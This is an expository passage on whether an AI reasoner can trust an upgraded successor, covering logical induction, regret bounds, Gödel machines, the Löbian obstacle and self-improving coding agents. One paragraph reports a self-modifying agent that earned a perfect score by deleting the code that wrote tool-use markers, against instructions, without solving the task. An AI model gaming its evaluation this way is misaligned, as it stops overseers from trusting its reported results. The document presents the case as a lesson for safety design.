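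The smooth version of Ind is necessary because some sentences are about the inductor's later probabilities. Suppose φₙ is true exactly when P_f(n)(φₙ) is below 50%. If the later probability is at least 50%, φₙ is false, so the inductor should not trust that probability. The later probability is eventually so close to 50% that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. With a sharp cut-off at 50%, the left side of the theorem would be 0, but the right side would be about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the theorem would be false.

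With the smooth version, a later probability just above 50% hardly counts as above it, so both sides are close to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that an inductor gives φₙ a very low probability if it supposes that its later probability is *exactly* 50%, but roughly 50% if it supposes only that the later probability is *extremely close* to 50%. It can trust its later self in general and still recognise the sentences that its later self is bound to get wrong.

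The theorem covers later states of the same inductor, and only in the limit, so it sets no deadline for self-trust to appear.

### A successor with different code

The self-trust theorem doesn't cover a successor that runs a different program. Its proof depends on the inductor's current and later prices belonging to one market. If today's prices were persistently lower than the later ones, a trader could buy from the inductor today and sell to it later. A different program sets its own prices, and the logical induction criterion doesn't require the old inductor to trade at them.

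The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues use for unpredictable digits also implies a limited form of trust in other programs. Let Q be a new program that gives each φₙ a probability, and suppose that the axioms settle every φₙ. Suppose also that whenever an efficient rule picks out a widely spaced selection of these sentences, those that Q rates above 95% are true at least 95% of the time in the long run. Then the old inductor learns to give φₙ a probability of at least about 95% conditional on Q rating it above 95%, except when it thinks such a rating very unlikely. The inductor only needs to be able to write down Q's code, so it can form this belief before anyone has run Q on φₙ.

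The condition concerns Q's accuracy over an infinite future. Someone considering the upgrade would most like to know this, but the old inductor can't confirm the condition beforehand.

In an actual upgrade, the old reasoner has to judge in advance whether to trust its successor, and that judgement is only as good as its model of the successor. In the first example, the old reasoner expects a score of 0.09 because it believes the successor's answers are reliable. If such claims are in fact true 70% of the time whatever the successor says, the average score will be 0.33, and the upgrade will have made the forecasts worse. The old reasoner would make the same calculation in both cases. A track record on settled questions or a proof about the successor's code can improve its model.

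The reasoners that most need a more accurate successor may be the worst at recognizing one. The forecaster who gives rain a 99% chance throughout a drought would expect a Brier score of 0.89 from a successor that it knows will say 5%. It would therefore reject the more accurate successor unless it had some reason to think that the successor knew more about the weather than it did.

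## Proving in advance that an upgrade meets a criterion

A proof about a reasoner's code can show that the reasoner meets a criterion before anyone relies on it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the logical induction algorithm meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficient trader can exploit its prices. Their proof uses only how the algorithm works, so the result is known before the algorithm runs, and no record of its answers could establish it.

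### Rice's theorem

No program can correctly determine, for every reasoner, from its code whether it is a logical inductor. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, if a property depends only on what a program outputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

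No program can tell whether any given reasoner is a logical inductor. Given any program P, we can build a reasoner that runs P for n steps on day n. As long as P has not stopped, the reasoner gives the prices of the logical induction algorithm. Once P has stopped, it prices every sentence at 0 forever, so a trader can collect a free share in "1 + 1 = 2" every day. This reasoner is therefore a logical inductor exactly when P never stops. A program that could identify logical inductors in every case could also tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

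The same construction shows that some reasoners meet the criterion even though no proof of this exists. If every logical inductor had a proof from some fixed set of true axioms, a program could find out whether P stops by running P and searching for the proof at the same time, but no program can do this for every P. A developer who insists on proof will therefore reject some upgrades that meet the criterion.

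However, Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a developer from writing one particular program together with a proof. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts lists, but programmers still prove particular sorting programs correct. Finding a proof may take years, but checking it in Lean is far easier. OpenAI's Lean proof about its 3-SAT algorithm, for example, bounds the running time on every input, including those that nobody will ever try. The easiest upgrades to certify are those that don't change the answers. If an upgrade just makes the code faster, the developer only has to prove that the old and new programs always compute the same prices.

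### Proofs about expected scores

A proper score can also serve as a specification if the developer states how the questions arise. One upgrade described earlier tries dividing a number by 2, 3 and 5 before guessing whether it is prime. For numbers drawn at random near 7.6 million, this improves the expected Brier score from 0.059 to 0.048. A developer can establish this by counting primes before the successor answers any questions.

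The guarantee applies only to that distribution of questions. If users ask only about products of two large primes, the old version assigns a probability of 6.3% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.004. The successor finds no small divisor, assigns 23.7%, and gets 0.056. The proof is still correct, but the upgrade has made the forecasts worse. For questions about elections or wars, nobody knows the distribution well enough to prove anything comparable.

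### A guarantee that holds for any outcomes

A *regret bound* limits how far a forecaster can fall behind the best member of a fixed set of forecasters who answer the same questions. It needs no assumption about the outcomes. The simplest example uses the log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

Suppose there are K forecasters. Give each a starting weight of 1/K, and forecast with the weighted average of their probabilities. After each outcome, multiply every forecaster's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Now multiply together the probabilities that this mixture gave to all the actual outcomes. The rescaling cancels out, leaving

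mixture's product = (1/K) × (sum of the K forecasters' products) ≥ (1/K) × (best forecaster's product).

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

mixture's total loss ≤ best forecaster's total loss + ln K.

For an upgrade, the two forecasters are the old version and the new one, so the mixture's total loss exceeds the better version's by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The table shows an example with two events, both of which happen.

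| Forecaster | Probability of first event | Probability of second event | Product | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| New version | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Mixture | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.98 |

The new version does better on the first event, so its weight rises from 50% to 60%. It then does worse on the second event, and the mixture finishes 0.25 behind the old version.

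The limit of 0.69 applies to the total loss, however many questions there are, so over 1,000 questions it averages 0.0007 per question. If the successor is better by 0.01 per question, it leads by 10 after 1,000 questions, and the old version's weight has fallen to about 0.005%. The mixture gradually adopts a good upgrade and drops a bad one, without anyone choosing between them. If the successor gives probability 0 to something that happens, its weight falls to 0 and the old version continues alone.

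A cautious developer can start the successor with a weight of 1%. The mixture can never fall more than about 0.01 behind the old version, though it may fall up to about 4.6 behind the new one. Similar bounds exist for other scores. For the Brier score, multiplying each forecaster's weight by e^(−s/2), where s is its latest score, keeps the mixture's total within 2 ln K of the total for the best of the K forecasters.

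The bound compares the mixture only with its members, so the mixture can be bad if both versions are. If both give rain a 99% chance throughout a drought, so does the mixture. The bound also covers only the total loss over all questions, so it allows a successor with a long lead to make a serious mistake on an important one. Suppose the successor leads by 10 and assigns a bank collapse a probability of 0.01%, while the old version assigns it 90%. The mixture assigns it about 0.014%. If the bank collapses, the mixture's loss on that question is 8.9, but its total loss is still within the bound.

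The weights also change only when questions settle. If no question settles until the end, both weights stay at 50%, and the mixture can lose up to 0.69 on each question instead of 0.69 in total. Questions that never settle provide no evidence about which version forecasts better. The bound also assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes, so it doesn't cover a published forecast that causes the event it predicts. It doesn't limit anything else the successor might do either, such as altering files.

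### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof for every change to its code. In *Gödel Machines*, the initial code contains axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own code and its utility function, along with a program that searches for proofs. When this program finds a proof that a rewrite is useful, the machine carries it out. The rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

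*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the machine must compare rewriting now with carrying on as it is. Carrying on includes continuing to search for a better rewrite, so showing that the new code is better than the old is not enough. The axioms can include probabilities, so the design allows for an uncertain world. The practical difficulty is finding an accurate enough model of a complex learning system, and then a proof about it. The machine also has to forgo any improvement that it can't prove useful from its axioms.

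### The Löbian obstacle

Even with a perfect model of the world, a system that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that relies on the same kind of proofs. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a simple agent with this problem. The agent has a safe default action and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It follows a suggestion only if the suggestion comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's.

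Suppose the suggestion is to install a successor with the same design and an equally good default. The agent would like to argue as follows.

1. The successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its default.

The agent can establish step 1 from the successor's code. Step 2 is a problem if the successor uses the same axioms, because the agent then has to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion. This includes proving that they never lead to 0 = 1, which means proving that they are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

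By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" can also prove φ. A system that could prove step 2 for every claim could therefore prove every claim, including false ones, and would approve any rewrite. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this *Löbian obstacle* to self-modification in 2013.

Simply adding an axiom of self-trust would be dangerous, as Fallenstein and Soares show with the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave itself unchanged for the next step. If it fully trusts its later self, it can reason that the later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed, so it decides to wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. An agent limited to the standard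 axioms can't complete this argument, so it presses the button.

The Gödel machine has the same problem. By default it continues to run as a Gödel machine, and it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, its proof checker might accept anything, including, by luck, the best possible action. The machine can't prove that this won't happen, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing as it is.

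### Ways around the obstacle

One way around the obstacle is for each successor to use weaker axioms than its predecessor. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but the seventh successor uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way.

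Fallenstein found a less restrictive method that uses an infinite sequence of sound theories. Each theory can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only for claims that a computer could check case by case, such as "at every time step, the AI has not destroyed the world". Because the sequence never ends, an agent can justify any number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares show that this limited guarantee is enough for some agents that add up utility over time and give less weight to the distant future, but they call a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

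Another approach is to use probabilities, because Löb's theorem concerns proof, and a reasoner can be highly confident in its successor without proving anything. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors is an example. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives preliminary theorems about decisions, where an agent counts as trusting its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that later self.

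The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation at once. If its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, it has no reason to modify itself, because it could choose the modified behaviour directly. It therefore avoids the original problem of having to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

Demski and colleagues' second theorem covers an agent that makes each decision separately, but it assumes that the agent never follows a pattern of choices that is worse as a whole than some alternative policy. They say that this assumes too much of what they wanted to prove, and they then try different assumptions for the same agent. Using probability doesn't by itself remove every difficulty either, since Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, from Paul Christiano and others, is vulnerable to almost the same procrastination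 paradox.

The obstacle arises only when the old system has to trust its successor's own reasoning. It doesn't prevent a proof that new code sorts correctly, or that a mixture of old and new forecasts stays within ln 2 of the better one. The mixture bound holds whatever probabilities the successor gives, so nobody has to show that the successor reasons soundly.

### Tests in place of proof

Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof requirement in their Darwin Gödel Machine, and later systems have also gone without it. The table shows how these systems performed before and after modifying themselves. The systems use different language models, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

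| System | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench (coding) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot (coding) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot (coding) | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents | Predicting which papers conferences accept | 0% | 71.0% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot (coding) | 50.8% | 93.3% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what an agent should change about itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents rewrite that procedure too. The agents initially scored 0% at reviewing conference papers because their answers were in the wrong format, so part of their gain came from learning the format. For comparison, an existing open-source reviewing agent scored 63.0%. The agents also learned to design reward functions for training a simulated robot, improving from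 0.060 to 0.372 on a task they had not practised. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the evaluation or the rule for choosing which agent to modify next.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent more evidence about its mistakes by letting it compare its own attempts at different tasks, or its attempt with another agent's at the same task. The language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, stayed the same throughout. With the finished tools and procedures, a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9%. The paper also proves that such comparisons make a repair more likely to succeed, but only in a simplified model where an agent is a list of features that are each right or wrong. The evidence about real coding agents still comes from benchmarks.

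The Huxley-Gödel Machine has a closer theoretical connection to Schmidhuber's design. It rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants, because an agent with a mediocre score may still have excellent descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the system's main theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate that value from the test results of the descendants produced so far.

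Without a proof, a system may find a way to improve its score without improving its work. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop a coding agent from inventing the results of tests it had never run. Whenever the agent used a tool, its code wrote a marker in the log. If the language model produced such a marker itself, the scorer counted this as a fabrication. One modified agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 without solving the problem, by deleting the code that wrote the markers despite instructions not to.

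Statistical tests can replace proof with a limit on the risk of error. Wu and colleagues divide a total allowed risk of, say, 5% among all the upgrades that a system will ever test. The kth test gets 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test and about 0.05% for the tenth. These amounts never add up to more than 5%, so if each test uses valid new samples, the chance that the system will ever accept an upgrade that is no improvement is at most 5%. In 2,000 simulated runs with 40 proposed changes each, a system that accepted every change that passed a quick screening test accepted at least one that was no improvement in 76.5% of runs.

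This guarantee holds only if the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget are outside the code that an upgrade can change. The agent that deleted its markers shows why this separation is needed. An upgrade to the evaluator itself would need a separate argument.

Strictly limiting the chance of ever making a mistake also makes a system reject many useful upgrades. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) instead limit the expected share of accepted upgrades that cause more than a tolerated loss. In their tests on question-answering and coding tasks, 45.59% of accepted changes were actually worse when the system accepted every change with a higher test score. Their method reduced this to 2.78%, and the final systems scored an average of 24.84 percentage points higher than the original ones. The guarantee assumes a limit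 on how much reusing the same test questions inflates the scores.

### Algorithms and trained networks

The proofs about logical induction and the mixture of forecasters concern algorithms short enough to write on a page. A trained neural network also runs a fairly short program, and a developer can prove simple facts about it, such as that its probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive answers add up to 1. But its accuracy depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has a description of those numbers that would let them prove how accurate the network will be on new questions. The coding agents have the same problem, because a new tool's effect depends on how the network inside the agent responds to it.

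A proof about a training method doesn't show that a particular network meets the criterion either. Wu and colleagues distinguish between certifying a network and certifying the procedure that produced it. A procedure may produce good networks on average over its random choices, but a single run can still produce a bad one. Evidence that one network is good also doesn't show that the next run will produce another good one.

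For some questions, a developer can require a proof with each answer instead of proving anything about the network. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) give the example of a student who gets an answer from a model that is right 90% of the time. The student can't tell from that average whether this particular answer is right. They therefore train models to prove to a simple, hand-written checker that each answer is correct.

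For example, a model might answer that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and add that 53 = 212 − 159. The checker confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

In general, the model may have to answer a series of questions from the checker about its answer. The checker may still accept a wrong answer, but with a small probability of at most s. This limit holds for every question and every model, even one with unlimited computing power that knows how the checker works. If a model convinces the checker on 95% of questions and s is 1%, it answers at least 94% of them correctly. A developer can replace the model with an unfamiliar successor and keep the same protection against wrong answers, though a worse successor may convince the checker less often. The method works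 only for questions whose answers a checker can verify, such as whether a number is prime. It doesn't cover a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, which no checker can reject as incorrect.
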